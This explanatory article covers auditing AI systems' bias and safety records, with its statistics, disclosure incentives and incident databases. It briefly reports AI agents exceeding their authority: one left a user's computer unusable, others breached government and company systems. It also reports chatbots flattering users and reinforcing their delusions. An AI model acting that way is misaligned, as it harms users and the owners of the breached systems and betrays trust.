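# Auditing AI systems' track records for bias and safety, and the reliability of self-reported evidence

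## What counts as an AI system's track record

An AI system's track record is the available evidence of how it has behaved in tests and in use, including test results, audits, complaints, accidents and the experience of people who have worked with it. Buyers, regulators and courts rely on this evidence because they cannot inspect the system well enough to predict what it will do. Much of the evidence comes from the company that sells the system, or reaches the public only with that company's consent.

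Suppose a city's personnel office is shopping for software to screen résumés. A salesperson offers a system that reads each application, scores it and passes the top scorers to a human recruiter. Other employers have used it for two years, the salesperson says, "with no complaints so far". That may well be true. Before it meant anything, the office would need to know:

- how many applications the system has scored, and for how many employers;
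- whether rejected applicants knew that software had scored them;
- where a complaint would have gone (the employer, the vendor, a regulator) and whether the salesperson has looked in all of those places;
- what the vendor counts as a complaint: a lawsuit, an angry email, a recruiter's query about odd rankings;
- whether anyone compared the results for men and women, or for older and younger applicants, without waiting for a complaint;
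- whether the earlier employers were filling similar jobs with similar settings;
- whether the version on offer is the version they used.

If job applicants were not told that an AI system was judging them, their lack of complaints is very weak evidence of a good track record. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) classifies the people harmed in a large public collection of AI failures, and puts job applicants among those who have to deal with an AI system to get something else they want. An applicant did not choose the product, has no account with the vendor and usually sees only a rejection. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 152 people working in or around algorithm auditing, and recommends that the law require organisations to tell people when an algorithm is judging them.

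### Incidents, near misses and exposure

The developer builds the system, the vendor sells it, and the deployer (here, the city) uses it. One company can fill all three roles.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an *incident* as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly caused harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists the harms that qualify: damage to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of laws protecting basic, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Unlawful discrimination in hiring counts as a breach of rights, so a system that screens job applicants can cause an incident without injuring anyone.

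A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, a hiring system might give every applicant with a foreign degree a score of zero, and a recruiter might notice before the rejection letters go out. Whether that belongs in the system's track record depends on which definition of an incident the record-keeper uses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The AI Incident Database, which Richards and colleagues studied, accepts "near harm" events. The European Union's AI Act requires reporting of "serious incidents", which are defined as events where harm has already happened. A vendor could therefore truthfully report several incidents under the first definition and none under the second. The aviation industry collects reports of near misses systematically because they reveal faults before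 anyone is killed, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

*Exposure* is the number of opportunities for harm, such as applications, conversations or miles driven. Zero complaints from 3 million applications is much stronger evidence of safety than zero from 300, and how many uses without incident it takes to show that a system is safe is a statistical question. Dividing the number of incidents by exposure gives a rate. Ten incidents may be a very good or very bad record, depending on the exposure.

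*Under-reporting*, the gap between the events that happened and those that were recorded, can make even a rate wrong. Sidhu and colleagues point out that some harms are so diffuse that neither developer nor deployer may be able to detect them, so recording them depends on the affected people coming forward. A rejected applicant would struggle to do so because they can't see anyone else's score.

### Bias and unsafe behaviour

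The city office would probably worry first about bias in decisions, such as a hiring system that passes over women or older people. Researchers call this allocative harm, because the system influences who receives a job, a loan or a benefit. Unequal accuracy is a different fault, in which the system works well for one group and badly for another. *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of image generators, lists this as quality-of-service harm.

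A system can select men and women at the same rate and still judge women less accurately. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, 60 of each are well qualified, and the system forwards 60 of each. If 54 of the forwarded men are qualified but only 30 of the forwarded women are, the system has rejected 6 qualified men and 30 qualified women. An office that looked only at selection rates would see nothing wrong. The formulas testers use for such comparisons differ in which of these numbers they take into account. Unequal accuracy can also lead to unequal decisions. If software misreads foreign transcripts, it lowers those applicants' scores, and fewer of them pass a cut-off. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating AI harms in settings such as hiring and medical diagnosis, describes the same process.

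Representational harm, meaning demeaning or stereotyped output, concerns how a system portrays people. A chatbot that makes every nurse a woman and every thief a foreigner does this kind of harm even if it has not affected anyone's chance of a job. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), which draws its categories from a 2023 taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues, treats biased allocation as a direct consequence of biased representation. That seems too strong for résumé screening. A system that outputs only a score doesn't portray anyone, but it can still favour men because the employer's past hires were men. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) list stereotyping and unequal performance separately in their catalogue of what developers and outsiders report. Buyers should also separate the two, because a good score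 on a test of stereotypes is very weak evidence about whom a system will select for interview.

Unsafe behaviour is separate from all of these. It includes dangerous advice, as when a helpline chatbot told people with eating disorders to diet, a case in the AI Incident Database. It also includes unauthorised actions by an *agent*, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a browser or a command line. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, mention an agent that made unintended changes to a user's computer and left it unusable. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites more serious recent breaches, in which autonomous OpenAI agents got into Australian government websites and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

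Bias in an AI system's decisions usually shows up only in a comparison across many people, since a single rejection letter could come from a fair system or an unfair one. But a single piece of lethal advice is enough to be evidence of unsafe behaviour. A file of complaints is therefore a poor way to find bias and a somewhat better way to find dangerous advice, provided the recipient recognised the danger.

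### Model, product and deployment

The salesperson's claim of no complaints could also refer to a model, a product or a deployment. A *model* is the trained program that turns an input into an output. Researchers mostly test it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. A *product* combines the model with a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation), filters, search, memory and routing that selects which model answers. A *deployment* is one organisation's use of the product. The city's deployment would include its job descriptions, its cut-off score and its recruiters' habits. If the recruiters also read low-scoring applications, the city will hire different people from an office where nobody reads them.

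Changing the components around a model, such as its system prompt, can be enough to change a system's behaviour. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company attributed this to a change to the system prompt. API users may get a model without the product's system prompt, so a test through the API could easily have missed the problem.

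For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026, once through the API and once through the chat window that ordinary users see. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. On a set of questions designed to catch social stereotyping, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% against 91.5%) but lower in the chat window (90.8% against 93.9%). The set had only 200 questions, so these leads amount to about three and six questions, too few to call either model fairer. But the reversal shows that a close ranking of models through the API need not hold for the chat products.

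Wang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the products by adding publicly circulating system prompts to their API requests, but the accuracy gap barely changed. The companies do not disclose exactly which model answers in the chat window, so part of the gap may come from a different model rather than from what the product adds to the model, though the practical result for a buyer is the same.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) used one AI model to play a user sliding into conspiracy theories or mania, and graded ChatGPT's replies over 56 conversations of 20 turns each. They counted bad behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and good ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. ChatGPT-4o scored nearly twice as high on bad behaviour through the API as in the chat window. With ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller and ran the other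 way, so no standard correction would fix the mismatch between API and chat results.

*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) adds that one model can behave differently depending on the provider, region, price tier and date, so a finding such as "model X showed bias B" may be incomplete.

The date of a test is especially important because developers update their systems often, sometimes without announcing it. Kirgis and colleagues built their test on an earlier one, Spiral-Bench, whose creator had run it on ChatGPT-5 through the API in mid-August 2025, shortly after the model's launch. In those conversations, bad behaviours outnumbered good ones by roughly ten to one. In early October, Kirgis and colleagues gave the same 14 opening prompts to the API model of the same name, and good behaviours outnumbered bad ones by a similar margin. Fourteen conversations are a small sample, but ChatGPT-4o's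 results hardly changed between the two rounds, which is evidence against a shift in the test itself. The most likely explanation is an unannounced update, though outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI changed.

In that case, the old record made the newer system look worse than it was, but an old record can just as easily make a newer system look better than it is. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic, and the company later wrote that changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings state the conditions under which they hold and expire when those conditions are no longer met. The salesperson's two years of clean use may cover several systems that share a brand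 name.

### Who produces the evidence, and who can hold it back

*First-party* or self-reported evidence is what a developer or vendor produces or releases about its own system. For chatbots, it usually takes the form of a *system card*, a document in which the developer describes a model and its tests. *Third-party* evidence comes from someone who neither makes, sells nor deploys the system. Evidence from an earlier customer fits neither category. The customer gains nothing from the next sale, but it chose the product and may not want to publicize a mistake.

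An *audit* is a check of a system, or of claims about it, against a stated standard. A buyer can't assume an audit is independent, because a company's own staff can carry one out. Costanza-Chock and colleagues call that a first-party audit. They call an audit by contractors "second-party" and one by auditors with no contractual tie to the company "third-party".

Independent auditors tend to have less access to the systems they assess. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies know their systems from the inside but have an interest in the result, while outsiders without that interest often cannot see enough to judge the risk. In the Marketplace radio interview *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*, Costanza-Chock likewise said that internal teams do not publish the problems they find, hired auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, and the outsiders who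 would publish have the least access.

| Kind of evidence | Who produces it | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Users, applicants, patients | Whoever receives them, usually the vendor or deployer |
| Public incident databases | Volunteers and editors, mostly from news reports | The companies that hold the logs |
| Filings required by law | Developers and deployers | The company, by judging an event not reportable; the regulator, by not publishing |
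| Outside tests for bias | Academics, journalists, regulators | The vendor, by refusing access |
| Independent safety tests | Outside evaluators | The developer, through access and contract terms |
| System cards and in-house tests | The developer | The developer |
| Commissioned audits | A contractor whom the company pays | The company, through a non-disclosure agreement |
| Investigations with company records | Regulators, courts, accident investigators | The company, unless the law compels it; then the investigating body |
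| Reference checks | Earlier customers | The customer; the vendor, by choosing which customers to name |

A company can withhold evidence that it did not produce. News reports of an agent's misbehaviour, for instance, rarely include its browser history or written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues consider these records useful for finding the cause, but the developer or deployer normally holds them. A company can also practise *selective reporting*, releasing only the favourable results, so that true statements mislead. The résumé vendor might be telling the truth about the complaints while withholding a test in which its system scored women lower.

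## What a clean record can prove

Suppose the résumé vendor's record is honest and complete. The system has scored 10,000 applications, and competent reviewers checked every score and found no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a system that rarely fails can easily score 10,000 applications without failing. But a buyer can calculate how high the rate could be before such a clean record became implausible.

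### The rule of three

If each use of a system fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean uses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%, since any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

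Under the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n uses without a failure is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. They credited the statistician Hanley and gave the rule for n above 30.

So 10,000 uses without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of 0.03%. If the vendor's customers process a million applications a day, that rate would mean 300 failures a day.

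The true rate may be far below the upper bound, so it is a mistake to treat the bound as an estimate. Suppose a new screening tool has no failures in 1,000 uses and an older one has 10 in 10,000. Comparing the new tool's upper bound (0.3%) with the old tool's observed rate (0.1%) makes the new tool look three times worse. The old tool's own upper bound is about 0.17%, so a buyer can conclude only that there is less evidence about the new tool. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods in this way, and adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism.

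Real records are seldom complete. If only a fraction r of failures is recorded, the chance that a use produces a recorded failure is r × p. The rule of three limits only that product, so the bound on p is 3/(r × n). If one failure in twenty is recorded, 10,000 apparently clean uses are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.6%. At that rate, the 10,000 uses would contain about 60 failures. On average three of them would be recorded, and there would be a 5% chance that none were.

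| Apparently clean uses | Bound if every failure is recorded | Bound if one in twenty is recorded | Failures a day the two bounds allow, at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20% | 10,000 and 200,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.6% | 300 and 6,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 1 and 20 |

The correction is only as accurate as the value used for r, which vendors rarely know, and public incident records have measurable biases. It also assumes that every failure is equally likely to be recorded. If rejected applicants never learn that software misread their transcripts, r for that kind of failure is zero, and a clean record of any length puts no upper limit on how often it happens.

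### How much driving is enough

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car has no higher a death rate, its developer would need about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the human rate). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

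That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a study would need about 11 billion miles. If the cars are only 5% safer, it would need 215 billion miles.

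Crashes are much more common than deaths, so testing a car's crash rate takes much less driving than testing its death rate. About 1.6 million crash-free miles would show that a car crashes no more often than the reported human rate of 190 per 100 million miles. A clean record can therefore settle whether a system causes frequent, minor harm long before it provides much evidence about rare, grave harm. Buyers of medical or hiring systems should ask which kind of harm a vendor's claim of "no incidents" covers.

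Under-reporting also complicates the comparison. Kalra and Paddock estimate that human drivers have 382 crashes per 100 million miles when unreported crashes are included, about double the reported rate. A developer that logged every crash, however minor, would look worse than it should compared with drivers who report about half of theirs.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Jones (2025) called the resulting 400-year figure for 8.8 billion miles "just silly" and questioned the assumption of only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, the same distance takes 14 years. The arithmetic is right, and fleets have grown since Kalra and Paddock wrote, when Google's had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. But a fleet of 100,000 cars normally exists only after the developer has begun selling them or carrying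 passengers, and Kalra and Paddock asked what test drives could prove *before* release. Jones's larger fleet gathers the evidence faster by exposing the public to the risk that the evidence is supposed to measure.

### Very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, began from a requirement that airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. They asked what an observer with no earlier knowledge of a program should expect after watching it run for t₀ hours without failure. On their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. To have even odds of a billion more hours without failure, the observer must therefore have already seen a billion, or about 114,000 years.

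By the same reasoning, someone who knows only that the résumé system has handled 10,000 applications without a failure should give roughly even odds that the next 10,000 will include one.

Littlewood and Strigini show why fixing every known fault, a defense vendors often give, reassures less and less as time goes on. Faults that cause frequent failures turn up early, and those that remain are rarer and harder to find. In one command and control system, after 40 failures and repairs, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time, and the system had run for 22 times that long to reach that point. After 130 failures, the average had risen to 1,054, but reaching it had taken 70 times that long. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one.

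Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the argument and corrected readers who had taken it to set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can prove. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available. They added that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt is now about the *test oracle*, the procedure that decides whether each answer was right. This matters for chatbots, where the grader is often another AI model. A developer can run ten million test conversations overnight, but a grader that misses half of the failures has the same effect as a record that omits half of them. If the grader misses an entire type of failure, the ten million conversations provide no evidence about that type.

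### What earlier evidence can add

People always know something about a real system before they audit it, and Bayesian statistics gives them a way to use that knowledge. They start with a *prior*, the probabilities they assign before seeing the record, and update those probabilities as the record comes in.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reworked the 275 million miles in this way. Suppose that before any road test, engineers are 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver, perhaps because it has a simple emergency-braking system that they could verify separately. The method deliberately makes the pessimistic assumption that the car is otherwise only just worse than a human, which would make it the hardest bad car to detect. The odds that the car is good start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19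 to 1, so the clean miles only have to make the bad car about half as likely, and 69 million are enough. With only 10% initial confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the car needs 476 million clean miles, far more than the standard calculation requires.

So a strong prior can save 200 million miles of driving, and a buyer should ask where it came from. If it rests on the developer's own description of its safety work, the buyer is combining a driving record with a sales claim. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also considered a developer that cites its earlier successes as evidence. If nothing is known beforehand about the developer's success rate, n successes out of n give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next product will succeed too. After five successes in a row, that probability is 6/7, or about 86%, which is far too low for a system that could kill people.

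Analysts cannot avoid choosing a prior by using a supposedly neutral one, because neutral priors give different results when there are no failures to go on. After 10,000 clean uses, a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 0.03%. The Jeffreys prior, also standard, gives about 0.02%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, conclude that it is "better to be candid than conservative", meaning that analysts should state what they know and show the full range of uncertainty. That seems right for a buyer too, provided the stated knowledge includes something the vendor did not supply.

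### When the assumptions fail

All of these calculations assume that the uses are independent and that the system and the conditions of use stay the same. AI products often violate all three assumptions.

The bound assumes that the uses are independent. Suppose the 10,000 clean uses came from 100 people with 100 conversations each, and each person's conversations either all go well or all go badly, because people keep asking about the same things. There are then only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3%, a hundred times higher than if all the uses were independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) works out the extreme case, in which the first result determines all the others. A system that fails slightly more often than once in 10,000 uses could then pass any number of tests with a probability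 of almost 0.9999.

They also studied an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that successive results are positively correlated. Under the most pessimistic beliefs compatible with that doubt, clean tests at first raise the assessor's confidence in the system, but after enough of them it falls towards zero. A very long run of successes starts to suggest that the tests were too easy or that the checker misses failures, so a vendor with a perfect score on an enormous test should expect questions about the test.

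If the developer updates the system, the old record counts only as far as the new version resembles the old. Zhao and colleagues calculate the effect of replacing the software in their example car, which has 69 million clean miles and a strong prior. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no less safe, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own to restore the 95% confidence. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. This is more than the original version needed, because a belief that the update is probably no worse is weaker support than the strong engineering evidence behind the original. When a chatbot's developer changes it without announcement, outsiders cannot tell when to restart the count.

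The same figures apply when the same car moves to a new city. A change of conditions can be harder to notice with software that screens job applicants, since nothing looks different when an employer that used to hire nurses starts hiring engineers. Hostile users are a more extreme case. A chatbot's clean record with ordinary users is little evidence of how it responds to someone searching for questions it handles badly, because that person's questions are nothing like a random sample of past ones.

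Even an assessor who tries to be cautious can be overconfident if the log is too coarse. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, modelled a monitor that decides whether a car must brake. The monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. A log that doesn't distinguish the two does no harm while there are no failures, but after a single failure the distinction can matter a great deal. In one of their cases, an assessor with the coarse log could regain 95% confidence after enough further clean operation. An assessor with the same background beliefs who knew the type of failure could not regain it after any finite amount, because those beliefs allowed for the possibility that a good monitor would almost never fail in that way. The coarse log therefore led to more confidence than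 the evidence warranted. A hiring vendor's log is similarly coarse if it counts "errors" without separating wrongly rejected applicants from wrongly accepted ones.

### Picking the best result

The discussion so far has covered a single system that nobody selected for its record. But developers usually build many variants of a model and release one, and they can often choose which test results to publish. This selection biases the published record even if every number in it is true.

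Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants and reports the highest score. Each score is the true level plus random noise. If the noise is normally distributed, the highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true level. The average excess is 0.56 standard deviations for the best of two and 2.5 for the best of 100.

On a test of 200 questions, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. The best of ten such models will score about 84% on average, then fall back to around 80% on new questions. Picking the best result also makes safety figures look better than they are. If ten variants each give dangerous advice in 2% of cases and the developer runs 1,000 test conversations on each, the best-looking variant will show a rate of about 1.3%.

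Selection also weakens the rule of three. A system with a true failure rate of 0.03% has a 5% chance of having no failures in 10,000 uses. If ten such systems are each used 10,000 times, there is a 40% chance that at least one has no failures. A buyer who hears only about that one should replace 3/n with roughly 5.3/n to keep 95% confidence. The same applies when the ten systems come from separate vendors and only the vendor with a clean record contacts the city's personnel office.

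These figures assume that the variants' errors are independent. When variants of one model all take the same test, their errors are partly correlated, so the inflation is smaller. And if some variants are better, choosing the top scorer partly selects for quality. Still, readers can't correct for selection without knowing how many results there were to choose from. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, therefore asks whether anyone ran the evaluation on earlier versions without reporting it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, asks developers to say whether a score belongs to the final version or the highest-scoring one, and how many full runs it is based on. Publishing the highest score is cautious in those tests, because a high score means danger, but it flatters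 the model on a test of fairness or safe behaviour, where a high score is good.

The simplest remedy is to test the chosen variant again on questions that played no part in choosing it.

### When silence is bad news

A developer can also publish nothing. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that buyers should assume the worst when a seller withholds information. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) calls the mechanism an "unraveling".

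Suppose that vendors' failure rates are spread evenly between 0 and 10%, that each vendor knows its own rate, and that anyone can verify a published figure. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, 5%, so every vendor with a rate below 5% gains by publishing. The vendors that remain silent then average 7.5%, so those between 5% and 7.5% publish too. This continues until only the worst vendor has any reason not to publish. Vendors therefore disclose their rates without a law requiring it, and buyers can infer that a silent vendor has the worst rate.

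The argument breaks down if buyers can't tell whether a vendor has any results to hide, as the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose that half of the vendors in the example never tested their systems. A silent vendor may then have no results, so buyers can't hold its silence against it as strongly. Vendors that tested now publish their results only if their failure rate is below about 5.9%. The other 41% of testers stay silent, and buyers can't distinguish them from vendors that never tested. Buyers assume a rate of 5.9% for every silent vendor, but those hiding results average 7.9%. Even if only a tenth of the vendors had not tested, about a quarter of the testers could still hide their results.

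Cost has a similar effect in a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia. If publishing costs vendors as much as a one-point rise in their perceived failure rate would, those with rates above 8% stay silent. At a higher cost, more vendors stay silent, including some with fairly good results.

*On closed-door AI safety research* lists innocent reasons AI developers may have for keeping safety findings internal, such as the time it takes to publish, the danger that a finding helps attackers, and the risk of contaminating future tests. It also reports what it calls limited anecdotal evidence that laboratories have held back some safety research partly because of public relations concerns. Each innocent reason makes silence easier to excuse, even when a developer's actual reason is a bad one.

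*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models another drawback of disclosure. A laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability can warn the public, which lets others prepare defences. But such evidence turns up more often in advanced projects, so a warning can also lead a rival to conclude that it is falling behind and speed up. A laboratory may therefore be silent because it has no evidence to publish, as in Dye's argument, or because it has evidence but decides that the drawbacks of publishing outweigh the benefits. In the model, laboratories with the most valuable lead lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they withhold warnings more often than others do whenever a warning might provoke the rival. Silence from a laboratory known to be ahead should therefore reassure outsiders less.

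Rewarding laboratories for reporting only partly solves the problem in this model. Over part of the range, a larger reward produces more warnings but also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. Ding's result is mathematical and includes no data on how often laboratories withhold anything. It also assumes that a warning contains no direct information about progress, though Ding notes that Anthropic published benchmark results when it warned in April 2026 about the hacking abilities of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview.

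Unravelling also requires buyers to notice when a company withholds information and to penalise it for doing so. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* gives reason to doubt that users of AI products do this. It argues that where products are easy to substitute, a developer can win more use with flattery and a trustworthy manner than with evidence that users can check. Investors face a related problem. Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, found that about two-thirds of more than 7,800 company filings about AI were overwhelmingly positive. We would expect this much good news if companies could leave out bad news with little penalty, but the count alone can't show how much bad news there was.

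If a vendor can stay silent because nobody knows whether it has results, finding out whether they exist helps even when they stay private. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares ways to publicise reviews that developers host for outside evaluators, ranging from complete secrecy to a rating to a full report. Under complete secrecy, nobody learns that a review took place, so a developer with bad findings looks the same as one that never had a review. Announcing only that the review happened doesn't reveal the findings, but it lets people ask why the developer has not released them. The city's personnel office can likewise ask the résumé vendor whether it has ever compared its scores for men and women, before asking what it found. If the vendor answers "yes, but we can't share the results", the office will no longer mistake it for a vendor that never made the comparison.

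## Public databases of AI incidents

A buyer who learns nothing from the vendor can still search for failures that became public. Three large collections gather them. By mid-2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, according to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 *hazards*, the OECD's term for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has more than 2,000 incidents, according to Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*

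All three depend mainly on the press, so the same event often appears in more than one, and adding up their entries would count it repeatedly. They differ considerably in how they turn a news story into an entry.

### From news report to entry

Volunteers find most of the stories in the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named people. Most of these contributors send in articles they happen to read about AI failures, rather than searching systematically.

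Human editors then decide what to admit. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for them: whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether that system helped to cause the harm, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is adequate. To judge whether the system helped to cause the harm, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The rules exclude benchmark failures, routine outages, false answers that nobody acted on, and most cases in which a built-in safeguard worked. For example, if a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, that is a near miss, but if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually isn't.

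One of the guide's examples is an emergency bankruptcy motion by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained AI-generated legal errors. Under the guide's rules, a contributor submits a news article about such a case, with its original title, author, date and full text. An editor searches existing entries for the firm and the case name to check whether the database already includes the event. The errors qualify because they reached a court; they would not if a lawyer had caught them in a private draft. The editor dates the incident to the day the firm filed the motion, even if newspapers reported it weeks later, and writes a neutral description of about 500 characters. The title can omit "allegedly" only if the firm has admitted the event or a court has established it. The editor also tags the developer of the AI system, the deployer (here the law firm), the harmed parties and the product,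 if anyone has named it.

If a judge later penalised the firm, the editor would attach that news to the same entry. The OECD's monitor might well create a second one, because software does the work there and it stops looking for related articles after four days. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process in use since November 2024:

1. A commercial news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening. The monitor retrieves the groups that concern AI, about 1,000 a day.
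2. A small language model discards groups that look irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
3. The models label each article separately, and the most common label among the articles wins.
4. Another model writes the title and summary and assigns the type of harm, the severity and the country, using three articles from different outlets.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

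The OECD's monitor covers far more news than the AI Incident Database's 123 volunteers can read, but it is worse at recognising repeat coverage of the same incident. Mengesha and colleagues found many more duplicates in the monitor than in the database, along with general articles about trends that describe no single event. Neither organisation checks whether press reports are accurate, so an entry in either collection is a sourced allegation.

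The AIAAIC repository covers similar public reports but has a wider scope. It includes simpler algorithms and automation as well as AI, and controversies as well as incidents. According to Popchanovska and colleagues, its classification of harms centres on the people affected, including those who never dealt with the system themselves.

Even careful editors must decide arbitrarily what counts as one incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm's harm began or ended, and editors could defend recording either one incident or one for every family. This matters especially for bias, because a biased system usually treats many people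 in the same way. Years of discrimination against thousands of people may therefore be recorded as a single incident, just as one car running a red light would be.

### Language models as classifiers

Classifying incidents by hand is slow. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database had more than 750 incidents, but people had classified only 214 under its main scheme for types of harm and 188 under a scheme for technical causes. The AI Incident Tracker, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), therefore uses a language model to read the database's reports and classify every incident in five ways, including severity, cause and type of risk.

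MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models' classifications of ten incidents with those of two expert reviewers, who worked independently and then settled their differences. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the experts scored only 0.31 against each other on severity before their discussion. Several models scored at least 0.31 against the experts' agreed answers, but a model can match a score that low without being very reliable.

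The models performed worst when assigning incidents to the risk levels of the European Union's AI Act. The experts had an agreement score of 0.56 with each other, while four of the eight models scored below zero, which is worse than chance. The researchers then had one model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the disagreements and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement with each other on all five classifications.

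That is encouraging, but the researchers tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to improve them. This inflates the result, just as reporting only the best score among several variants would. With ten incidents, one changed answer moves the simple agreement rate by ten percentage points. MIT plans a larger study with some incidents set aside for checking. Until then, the tracker is more useful for finding incidents of a certain kind than for showing that incidents are becoming more severe.

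### Which harms get in

A classifier can only sort what has reached the database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm has to pass:

- **Detection:** someone is able to notice the harm.
- **Attribution:** someone recognises that an AI system was involved.
- **Recording:** someone makes a record, and the record survives.
- **Disclosure and reporting:** the record reaches a person who reports it.
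- **Capture:** the database picks up the report.
- **Scope:** the event fits the database's definition.

If each of the six filters let through half of the harms that reached it, only one harm in 64 would end up in the database. The true fractions are unknown and vary greatly between kinds of harm.

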